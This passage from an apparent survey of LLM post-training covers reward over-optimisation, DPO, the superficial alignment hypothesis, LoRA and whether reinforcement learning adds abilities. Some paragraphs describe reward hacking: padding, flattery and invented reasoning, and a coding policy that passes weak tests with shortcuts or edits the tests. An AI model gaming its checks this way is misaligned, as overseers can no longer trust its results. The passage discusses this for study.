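when every answer in the data is relevant to the prompt. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve beats the average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$. Moving $K$ nats from the reference model is roughly equivalent to choosing the best of $e^K$ answers, and $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ answers. Whichever number is smaller limits the gain.

On this account, the distance a policy can usefully move from its starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 nats. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum quality by only about 40%.

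To test the rule, Aouad's team used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its labels. They measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach as the number of comparisons grew from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fitted the smallest model slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger models with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ had a small but statistically significant advantage. The results are therefore much stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

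The experiment selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy, and its labels came from a model. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged how often the summaries beat those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate generally rose and then fell.

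Models with a weak penalty often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse, and the smallest model got worse soonest. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about equally well. Adding a correction for length did not prevent the decline, so the models were not just exploiting a preference for longer summaries.

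Part of the explanation is that the DPO loss only covers answers in the data. Suppose one labeller prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with anything. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that gives each of them 50% therefore has the same loss as one that gives them equal but tiny probabilities and C almost everything. PPO samples from the policy during training, so a policy that kept producing C would incur the KL penalty, but DPO does no such sampling. In a small artificial task, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw DPO move substantial probability to answers that were not in the data.

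The DPO loss is also a poor guide to when to stop training. Among models of the same size, the policy's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs had no clear relationship with the quality of its summaries. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) restates the findings for both RLHF and DPO without revising them. It treats padding, flattery and invented reasoning as complementary strategies that together widen the gap between the optimised reward and true quality.

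### The reward model's own starting point

A more accurate reward model lets the policy move further from its starting point before quality falls, and that accuracy depends partly on the language model the reward model was built from. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) turned 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters into reward models, using the same preference data for each. They tested the results on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs of answers in which the better one is known. Replacing a Llama 3 model, the most common choice, with the best model of similar size improved the score by 3% to 14%.

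Starting models that did well on standard benchmarks tended to make better reward models, with correlations of 0.8 or more for many benchmarks. The most consistent predictor was ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another. This fits the view that a reward model relies on knowledge and reasoning from earlier training. But the 40 models had all gone through both pretraining and post-training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

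In a smaller comparison, Ahrabian and colleagues compared reward models built on different versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The one built on the base model scored 72.9 overall, while the one built on the Tülu 3 version after SFT scored 84.2. Their scores were close on easy chat questions, at 93.9 and 95.3. On hard ones, the base model version scored 53.7, barely better than guessing, and the SFT version scored 70.8. Later post-training stages lowered the overall score by 3% to 5%.

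*RewardBench 2* (2025) likewise reports that every post-trained version of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B made a better reward model than the corresponding base model. The best starting point was Meta's own Instruct version of Llama, not a Tülu model. SFT therefore seems to help in general, but the effect of later stages is less clear.

### Training without a KL penalty

RLVR works even without the KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, and Lambert says developers often turn it off. The main reason is that a program checks the answers, and a program has no training data for the policy to move away from. A checker that accepts 28,356 as the answer to "417 × 68 =" will accept it however strangely the policy words its reasoning, whereas a reward model would have to extrapolate from its training data to score such unfamiliar text.

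A penalty is also more of a drawback when the reward is reliable, because it holds back real improvements. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a success rate of one in a thousand can rise to 96%, but a rate of one in a million only to about 2%.

Pass-or-fail rewards also push a policy less strongly towards a single answer. A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so maximising its score favours one answer. A checker gives every right answer the same reward, so a policy that produces many different right answers scores as well as one that always produces the same one. But without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, nothing in the objective preserves that variety.

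Even without the penalty, the policy's movement is limited because training ends after a limited number of updates and methods such as PPO restrict the size of each one. The success of RLVR without the penalty therefore does not show that moving far from the starting model is harmless. It does count against the claim by Korbak and colleagues, at least as a general rule, that reinforcement learning without the penalty leads to degeneration.

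A checker can also fail to measure what it is meant to measure. Suppose a task asks for a function that identifies leap years, and the tests use only 1969, 1972 and 2000. A function that calls every fourth year a leap year passes, although it gets 1900 wrong. So does a function that just looks up those three years in a list. If the policy can edit files, it might also change the tests.

A KL penalty would not help much here. Suppose the reference model writes a correct solution to a harder task once in 100,000 attempts and a shortcut that passes the tests once in 1,000. Both get a reward of 1, so the optimal policy keeps the shortcut 100 times as likely as the correct solution. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it produces the shortcut about 95% of the time. Adding a test that the shortcut fails would remove its reward directly. Fixing a reward model usually requires new comparisons and retraining, and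 the retrained reward model may make new mistakes elsewhere.

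## How little must be added to a pretrained model

A model can stay close to its starting point and still behave very differently. Since 2023, researchers have looked for the smallest addition that turns a pretrained model into a useful one, measuring it in examples, prompt tokens, parameters or bits. This addition is often surprisingly small, but its size depends on the task and on how well the model has to do it.

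### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known claim of this kind is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training, which they call alignment, only teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already continue a text in many ways, and later training picks out the way that suits an assistant. If so, they reasoned, a small set of examples should be enough.

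To test this, they trained LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples using SFT and no preference training. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 and adapted the last 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

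Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models available in April 2023 on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same LLaMA model that the team had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

This was good evidence that 1,000 careful examples can produce a likeable assistant, but weaker evidence about where knowledge and capabilities come from. The percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so the workers still preferred GPT-4 outright 57% of the time. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, an early online critique, criticises the hypothesis as vague and the study for having no benchmark tests. The small dataset also had only 13 examples of how to handle a harmful request, and LIMA responded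 safely to just 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

### Prompting without any training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested URIAL, a method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and places the same 1,011 tokens before every request. These tokens describe a helpful and honest assistant and give three sample questions with well-organised answers. OpenAI's models then rated the responses to 1,000 requests on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety, using a scale from 1 to 5.

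The base version of Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL and 3.33 with only a plain template. Meta's chat version, trained with SFT and RLHF, averaged 4.67. Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with URIAL and 4.44 after its developer's SFT. The prompt worked less well on Llama 2 7B, a weaker base model, which scored 4.33, below its chat version's 4.47.

Lin and colleagues modelled their sample answers on the style of ChatGPT, with lists and a friendly summary, which may have raised the scores from judge models made by the same company. They also say that a model may still need training for coding, mathematics and work as an agent.

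A second experiment measured where fine-tuned models differ from their base models. The chat version of Llama 2 7B wrote answers, and the researchers checked how the base model ranked each chosen token, given the same preceding text. The chosen token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time. In three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. These were typically words like "However", "cannot" and "Here", not names or facts.

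Lin and colleagues take this as strong support for the hypothesis, but a small share of tokens can make a large difference. A single "cannot" near the start can turn a whole answer into a refusal. If 12 tokens in a 200-token answer fall outside the base model's top three, the model gives each of them a probability of at most 25%, because at least three other tokens are at least as likely. It would choose all 12 at most about once in 17 million tries, even if it got every other token right.

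### Tasks where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks with more objective scores. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing sets of up to 10,000 examples. In mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that combine several facts, accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

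$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the pattern has to stop somewhere, but it did not stop after the first thousand examples.

They also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the GSM8K-trained model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84% of the time and the other model's less than 1% of the time. A preference test like LIMA's can therefore miss a threefold difference in accuracy, although the judge did favour the more accurate model on questions that combined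 several facts.

The types of mistake suggest that the extra examples mainly improved reasoning. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, when the models had mostly learned the expected format, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a good account of how models learn style but a poor account of how they learn tasks.

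Their test of new knowledge is harder to interpret. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100 news events from after its training data ended, using direct questions about each event. Its score on those questions rose from 8% to 65%. A version first trained on multi-step questions reached 81%, and the team took this as a sign that such training helps a model absorb facts. But that version started at 32%, so it gained 49 points while the base model gained 57. The benefit was clearer when the prompt supplied the news and the question needed a second step, where the base model gained 22 points and the other version gained 44. Models can evidently learn facts after pretraining, but this is consistent with *LIMA*'s claim that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, because 100 news events are a tiny addition.

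Nathan Lambert objects mainly to the word "superficial". In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model a great deal and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but says these gains do not always carry over to harder skills. He compares post-training to Formula 1, where a team starts the year with a new chassis and engine and then finds most of its speed through aerodynamics and other adjustments. Between two releases of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model he worked on, better post-training raised the average score from 35 to 48 with most of the pretraining unchanged. Lambert still thinks post-training mostly draws out behaviour latent in the base model, so his disagreement with *LIMA* is less about where abilities come from than about how much work it takes to bring them out.

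### Measuring the addition in bits

Much of this dispute depends on what counts as knowledge, a capability or a format. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a quantity. A task, in their definition, is a range of inputs together with a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

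$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solved school word problems from nothing would be very long, because it would have to contain English, arithmetic and a way of planning the steps. If the program can use a pretrained model with parameters $\theta$, it may be far shorter. Its minimum length is then $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, and the saving is the information that the model contains about the task:

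$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

The hypothesis is then that many tasks are complex on their own but need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how the score rises as the program gets longer, without setting a cut-off for "short".

No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case. But any program that reaches a given score sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest one that does, so the team wrote many programs and kept the highest-scoring one at each length. Some stored a prompt, some stored training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering, and others stored a small set of extra parameters.

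The length of a program was the size of its Python script plus everything it stored. Existing software libraries did not count towards the length. Each parameter usually took 16 bits. Text took less space because the model can compress it, and text that is more predictable to the model compresses further. The scripts for prompts and fine-tuning were about 2,800 to 3,700 bits long.

The three pretrained models in the study solved 2.6% to 29.6% of the GSM8K problems with an empty prompt. The table shows results for some of the longer programs. SmolLM3 is a 3-billion-parameter open model, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

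| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | English to French | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5% |
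| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |

The program in the first row is about as long as a short paragraph, and most of it is probably script. A prompting script took 3,704 bits, so if this program used a prompt, as most of the shortest ones did, the prompt took only about 650 bits. InstructGPT's rankings could have held up to 76 kilobytes, about 140 times the length of the whole program.

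The team also uses the first two rows to answer Raghavendra and Lambert. Raising the score from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program 275 times as long, and even longer programs barely improved on that. Because the target score is part of the definition, a short program can be enough to do a task fairly well even if doing it very well takes a much longer one, so both sides can be right. But a hypothesis with no cut-off for length or score is hard to refute.

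### What pretraining and post-training each change

Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran the same methods on Olmo 3 7B with random parameters. Training on up to 395,000 mathematics examples gave a best score of 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model. On IFEval the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. The random model probably did better on IFEval because nonsense can easily satisfy some of the rules, such as avoiding commas. This comparison is some of the most direct evidence that pretraining supplies most of what fine-tuning uses. It doesn't show that fine-tuning could never replace pretraining, since 395,000 short examples are a tiny amount of text compared with the 5.9 trillion tokens that Olmo 3 7B was trained on.

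After post-training, models needed far fewer bits to reach high scores. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed 5 million bits for its best score on GSM8K and 25 million for its best on IFEval, as the table shows. For the post-trained model, using more than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made almost no difference to the scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to access. In their results, post-training also raised the best score that any program reached. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

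The post-training data for both models included the training sets for GSM8K and IFEval, so the post-trained models had already learned some of what the programs would otherwise have had to store. The team accepts that this may partly explain the drop in length. The models also went through mid-training between the two checkpoints, and their post-training combined several methods. The drop therefore cannot be attributed to preference optimisation alone.

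All the lengths are upper bounds, and some are probably far too high. The 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 are roughly the space needed to store all its parameters, but the mathematics data used to train them compresses to about 30 million bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training should in principle produce the same model at less than a thousandth of the length. No one can yet estimate $C(T_\delta)$, the length without a model, well enough to calculate how much information a model contains about a task.

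### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a compact way to store a change to a model. Most of a network's parameters are in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Instead of changing such a matrix $W$ directly, LoRA leaves it fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant, and training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. The rank is the number of columns in $B$, which is also the number of rows in $A$. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but a rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192.

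Thinking Machines Lab compared training adapters of different ranks with training every parameter. For Llama 3.1 8B, rank-1 adapters across the whole network have about 3 million parameters, less than 0.04% of the model. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH, they reached the same peak accuracy as full training. The lab chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data is known to improve its mathematics, making it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. In a larger experiment with harder problems and a Qwen3 base model, adapters of every size learned at almost the same rate as full training. In both experiments, the models began to write longer reasoning and go back over their own steps. The lab had expected small adapters to be enough because the rewards provide so little information.

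SFT needed larger adapters. High-rank adapters matched full training on typical post-training datasets, but low-rank ones did worse once the data exceeded their capacity. Large batches also reduced performance more with adapters than with full training.

The location of the parameters also mattered. Adapters on only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, did worse than adapters on the layers that process each token separately, even when both had about the same number of parameters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that retraining only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B gave low accuracy for the length of program it required.

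Morris and colleagues went much further and trained just 13 parameters (26 bytes). Reinforcement learning on these parameters raised a Qwen2.5 model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, close to the 95% it reached with more trained parameters. Each of the 13 numbers controls a fixed random pattern of changes shared by many parts of the network, so together they can alter a very large number of weights. But according to *TinyLoRA*, a summary on the training site DAIR.AI, the starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. Improving an existing assistant on one kind of problem is a much smaller job than turning a base model into an assistant. These adapter experiments also used rewards from checked answers, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences.

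### Why a small change can have a large effect

Adding "in French" to the moon-landing prompt changes almost every word of the answer, because a few bits are enough to select an ability the model already has. Since a small addition can have large effects, "superficial" is a confusing name for the hypothesis.

Adapters can work in a similar way. When a rank-1 adapter receives an input $h$, it adds $\gamma B(Ah)$ to the output. $Ah$ is a single number that measures how well the input matches one pattern, and $B$ is the direction in which the adapter pushes the output. Suppose the network already has a pattern for "the reader is a small child" and another that leads to short words. An adapter could connect the two with a few thousand numbers, and the connection would apply to every token of every answer written for a child. Real adapters are unlikely to be this simple, but they too can reuse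 what the network has already learned.

Small changes to a model have a larger effect when it generates text one token at a time, because each token affects all the later ones. Lin and colleagues found that base and fine-tuned models differed most in the first few tokens of an answer and less in later ones. Once an answer began "Thank you for asking! The", the base version of Llama 2 could supply the correct information by itself.

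Suppose a base model responds to the moon-landing prompt with an explanation 1% of the time and with more requests 99% of the time. The choice depends on the difference between the network's scores for the two responses. Raising the score for an explanation by 4.6 makes the two equally likely, and raising it by another 4.6 makes an explanation 99% likely. Neither step requires the model to learn anything about the Moon or to forget how to write lists of requests. Because the model need not forget its old behaviour, unwanted behaviour may also survive this kind of training.

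## Does post-training add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

When a benchmark score rises after post-training, the model may be solving problems it could not solve before, or it may be more consistently solving problems it already sometimes got right. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that a rise from 30% to 60% fits either explanation. Telling them apart requires examining more closely what the model could do before post-training.

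### Exam scores before and after RLHF

The best-known comparison for preference optimisation is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams to GPT-4's base model and to the version trained with RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI took this as a sign that post-training had not substantially altered the model's capabilities.

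Scores on individual exams changed more than the average did. The RLHF model scored higher on the quantitative part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school (67.5% against 57.5%), and lower on SAT mathematics (86.2% against 91.4%). Its score on a chemistry olympiad paper rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, a gain of seven questions out of 60. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

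Multiple-choice questions test knowledge and reasoning but not how well a model writes an answer, which is where preference training has its most visible effect. OpenAI did not compare the two models on free-response questions, because how it collected those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. In the Tülu 3 results, DPO greatly improved the largest model's scores from a judge on open-ended answers but made it slightly worse at competition mathematics.

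### Counting success over many attempts

Most research on this question now uses problems with checkable answers, because researchers can let a model try the same problem many times. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@256 of $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 0.92, on that problem. If it were allowed only one attempt, it would almost always fail.

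In practice, researchers don't know $p$. They sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The benchmark score is the average over all the problems, and a model that scores lower at small $k$ can score higher at large $k$. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems and the base model solves each of them 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves 60 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 40.

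| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 4 | 19% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at 18 attempts. With one attempt, the score is the average success rate, which is far higher for the trained model. With many attempts, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time counts almost as much as one it solves 90% of the time, so the score mostly depends on how many problems the model never solves. Reinforcement learning could increase that number if it strengthened the approaches that work on most problems and made rarer ones disappear.

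### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found curves that cross in this way on every benchmark they tried. In mathematics, they compared base models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. A program rewarded correct final answers, so the training did not use preferences. The tests ranged from GSM8K's school word problems to AIME 2024.

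The trained models were ahead when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models caught up when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. At 128 attempts, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in the Minerva benchmark than its trained version did. Two other trained models, known for their strong AIME results, began with a lead of nearly 30% and also fell behind as $k$ grew. The base models' prompts contained no worked examples, which probably put them at a disadvantage.

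The team found the same result for programming and for questions about images. But training a base model directly is unstable on those tasks, so the team compared models that had already been through some post-training with versions further trained with RLVR. Those results measure what RLVR adds to earlier post-training, not what it adds to pretraining.

In mathematics, a model can guess a correct answer, and 1,000 attempts give it many chances to do so. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model solved 25 such problems and gave sound reasoning at least once for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with sound reasoning at least once for 23. On similarly hard AIME problems, the base model reasoned soundly at least once on five of six and the trained model on four of six. In programming,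 it is nearly impossible to pass every unit test by guessing.

The team also measured how probable the trained models' reasoning was under the base models, and found that it was already within the range of what the base models might generate. They concluded that RLVR makes correct reasoning easier to sample without adding new kinds of reasoning, and that, as training continues, it often reduces the number of problems a model can solve at all. They limit this conclusion to current methods and suggest that larger training runs or more interaction with an environment might give a different result.

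### What a short training run changes

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked at the individual problems that training had fixed in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. The training used rewards from checked answers. When the base model always picked its most probable token, it got 29 GSM8K problems wrong that the trained model got right. They then sampled 64 answers to each of these problems from the base model. On average it solved 60% within four attempts and 91% within 16, and it solved all 29 at least once in 64.

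Reinforcement learning had therefore not given the model an entirely new ability to solve any of the 29 problems. But the base model's success rate on a single random attempt was already 23.5%, so the problems were not at the edge of its ability. GSM8K is also an easy benchmark by current standards. The result doesn't show what would happen on problems that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts.

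In another experiment, Du and colleagues separated correct reasoning from correct presentation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a reward that required the right number inside a special marker. A short training run raised the share of answers with the right number inside the marker from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share with the right number in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. The researchers then found the patterns of internal activity that training had strengthened most. These mainly concerned arithmetic symbols, line breaks and the start of new steps. Adding these patterns to the original model, without reinforcement learning, gave it about the same scores as the trained one.

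Worked examples in the prompt can also replace part of the training by showing the base model what is expected of it. In a further comparison by Du and colleagues, worked examples raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the trained model scored without them. On MATH-500, a harder set, examples raised the base model's accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, which closed only about a third of the gap to the trained model's 61.4%.

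### Evidence that training adds something

The same study provides some of the evidence for new abilities. When Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps, the share of right answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they describe as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The percentages fit a test of 120 problems, which would make the gain 13 problems. They also mention *ProRL* (2025), which reports that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. If that is right, short training runs may not show everything the method can do.

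Du and colleagues also identified a group of internal features that the trained model relied on for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features made almost no difference. Unlike formatting, the arithmetic ability could not be produced in the base model just by strengthening the relevant features, which gained about 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The trained model kept the features active while it wrote its answer, but in the base model they gradually faded. The features were present before reinforcement learning, which seems to have added the ability to keep using them.

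In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to how pass@k counts success and propose CoT-Pass@K, which checks the chain of thought (the model's written reasoning) as well as the final answer. This could matter on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once.

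The rewards in this research also came from checked answers. Wen and colleagues conclude that such rewards encourage correct reasoning even though they depend only on the final answer. This is plausible because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning, so rewarding right answers favours it on average. Zhai and colleagues cite Wen's paper alongside Yue's as evidence that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities, but its conclusion supports the opposite view.

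Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all of Yue's results. Nearly all the GSM8K successes that the team read included sound reasoning, although they read the answers to only a few dozen problems. Base models also caught up in programming, where guessing hardly ever works. CoT-Pass@K also has a practical drawback, because a person or model has to judge the reasoning and can make mistakes.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@32 in mathematics, and interprets this as an expansion of what the model can do. But Yue's base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up, so a lead at 32 attempts could still disappear with more. *RL Excursions* also found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher one afterwards, which suggests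 that the starting model matters a great deal even when training improves both measures.

### Agents that search in several steps

The results look different when a model works as an agent, using tools and reacting to what it finds. *KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, describes an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents, sometimes taking up to 200 steps. The agent started as GLM 4.5 Air, an open model. Its reward came from comparing its answers with reference answers, not from preferences.

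One version of KARL learned to write reports on biomedical questions. The researchers recorded its best score in $k$ attempts at each question, for $k$ up to 16. Each of three rounds of training raised this score at every $k$. After the third round, the agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the starting model's best in 16.

Another version of the agent trained on questions with a single answer that is hard to find. The researchers left out questions that the starting model had solved in all 16 attempts or in none. After training, the agent solved 37.2% of the questions that the starting model had never solved, though not in every attempt. It had not trained on these questions, so something it learned from the others carried over.

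However, 16 attempts are too few to show that a model cannot solve a question. A model that solves a question 2% of the time has a 72% chance of failing 16 times in a row. If it fails all 16 attempts on a set of such questions, another 16 attempts without any training would make about 28% of them look newly solved. Chance may explain some of the gains in KARL's results, but it would also cause losses. Only 6.4% of the questions that the starting model always solved dropped to being solved sometimes, and none dropped to never. The improvement is probably real, but it may not hold when the models get hundreds of attempts.

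Zhai and colleagues tested up to 64 attempts and varied how many times the agent could search. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each allows up to $T$ rounds of searching. Some questions need more than one search, however many attempts the agent gets. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it has to find the director's name first.

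One experiment started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, and trained copies of it on the same 200 questions. One copy learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward when its answer matched the correct one. Another learned through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a worked search for each question. The table shows the results on 100 new questions that needed two linked searches, with up to five rounds allowed.

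| Attempts | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 27.4% | 33.5% |
| 4 | 53.5% | 48.9% | 54.1% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 64.1% | 69.0% |
| 64 | 77% | 73% | 81% |

Zhai and colleagues found the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. The agent trained with reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the starting model on a single attempt but outperformed it as the number of attempts grew. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do on tasks of this kind.

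This conclusion rests on small numbers. The trained agent solved five questions that the starting model had failed 64 times, and it failed one that the starting model had solved. If each of these six changes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. On a set of mathematics problems unrelated to the training, three problems changed in each direction. The comparison with SFT is more convincing, since reinforcement learning solved nine questions that SFT did not, and SFT solved only one that reinforcement learning did not.

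Both the trained agent and the starting model stopped improving noticeably after two rounds, so the trained agent had not learned to search for longer. On the five questions that it newly solved, the starting model had usually found the right page but then repeated its first question, searched too narrowly or picked out the wrong name. The trained agent copied the right name and searched for it. Zhai and colleagues explain the gain as a shift towards strategies that the starting model already had. They also say the starting model could not solve the new questions in any number of attempts, but their data can't establish this. If the model had a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt, it would still have a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

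### What counts as having an ability

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to be able to solve a problem. Under Zhai's formal definition, a model can solve a problem if it has a nonzero chance of succeeding at least once in unlimited attempts. Language models give every token some probability, however small, so by this definition even a network with random parameters would be able to write any proof that fits within its length limit.

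Yue and colleagues recognise the difficulty and reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a feasible number. Their sampling method also discarded the least likely tokens at each step, so the models could not produce some answers at all. But a different setting would have ruled out different answers, and it would be odd if a model's abilities depended on a setting of the sampling software.

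A usable definition therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose the term "accessible support" for everything a model can practically produce within a finite budget. Training elicits a capability when it makes behaviour within this range more frequent, and creates one when it brings new behaviour into the range. The type of training does not determine which has happened. Reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty mostly reweights what the model already does, while SFT on solutions found by a search program may teach the model something it would never have produced.

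This makes the question clearer, but the answer still depends on how many times researchers sample the original model. Suppose it gives the right answer once in 10,000 attempts. With a reward of 1 for right answers and $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty gives the right answer 69% of the time. A researcher who had sampled the original model 64 times would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing a success, and would probably call this a new ability. A researcher who had sampled it 100,000 times would almost certainly have seen several successes, and would call it elicitation. Li and Liu accept that the boundary depends on the sampling budget and method, and they don't offer a single way to measure it.

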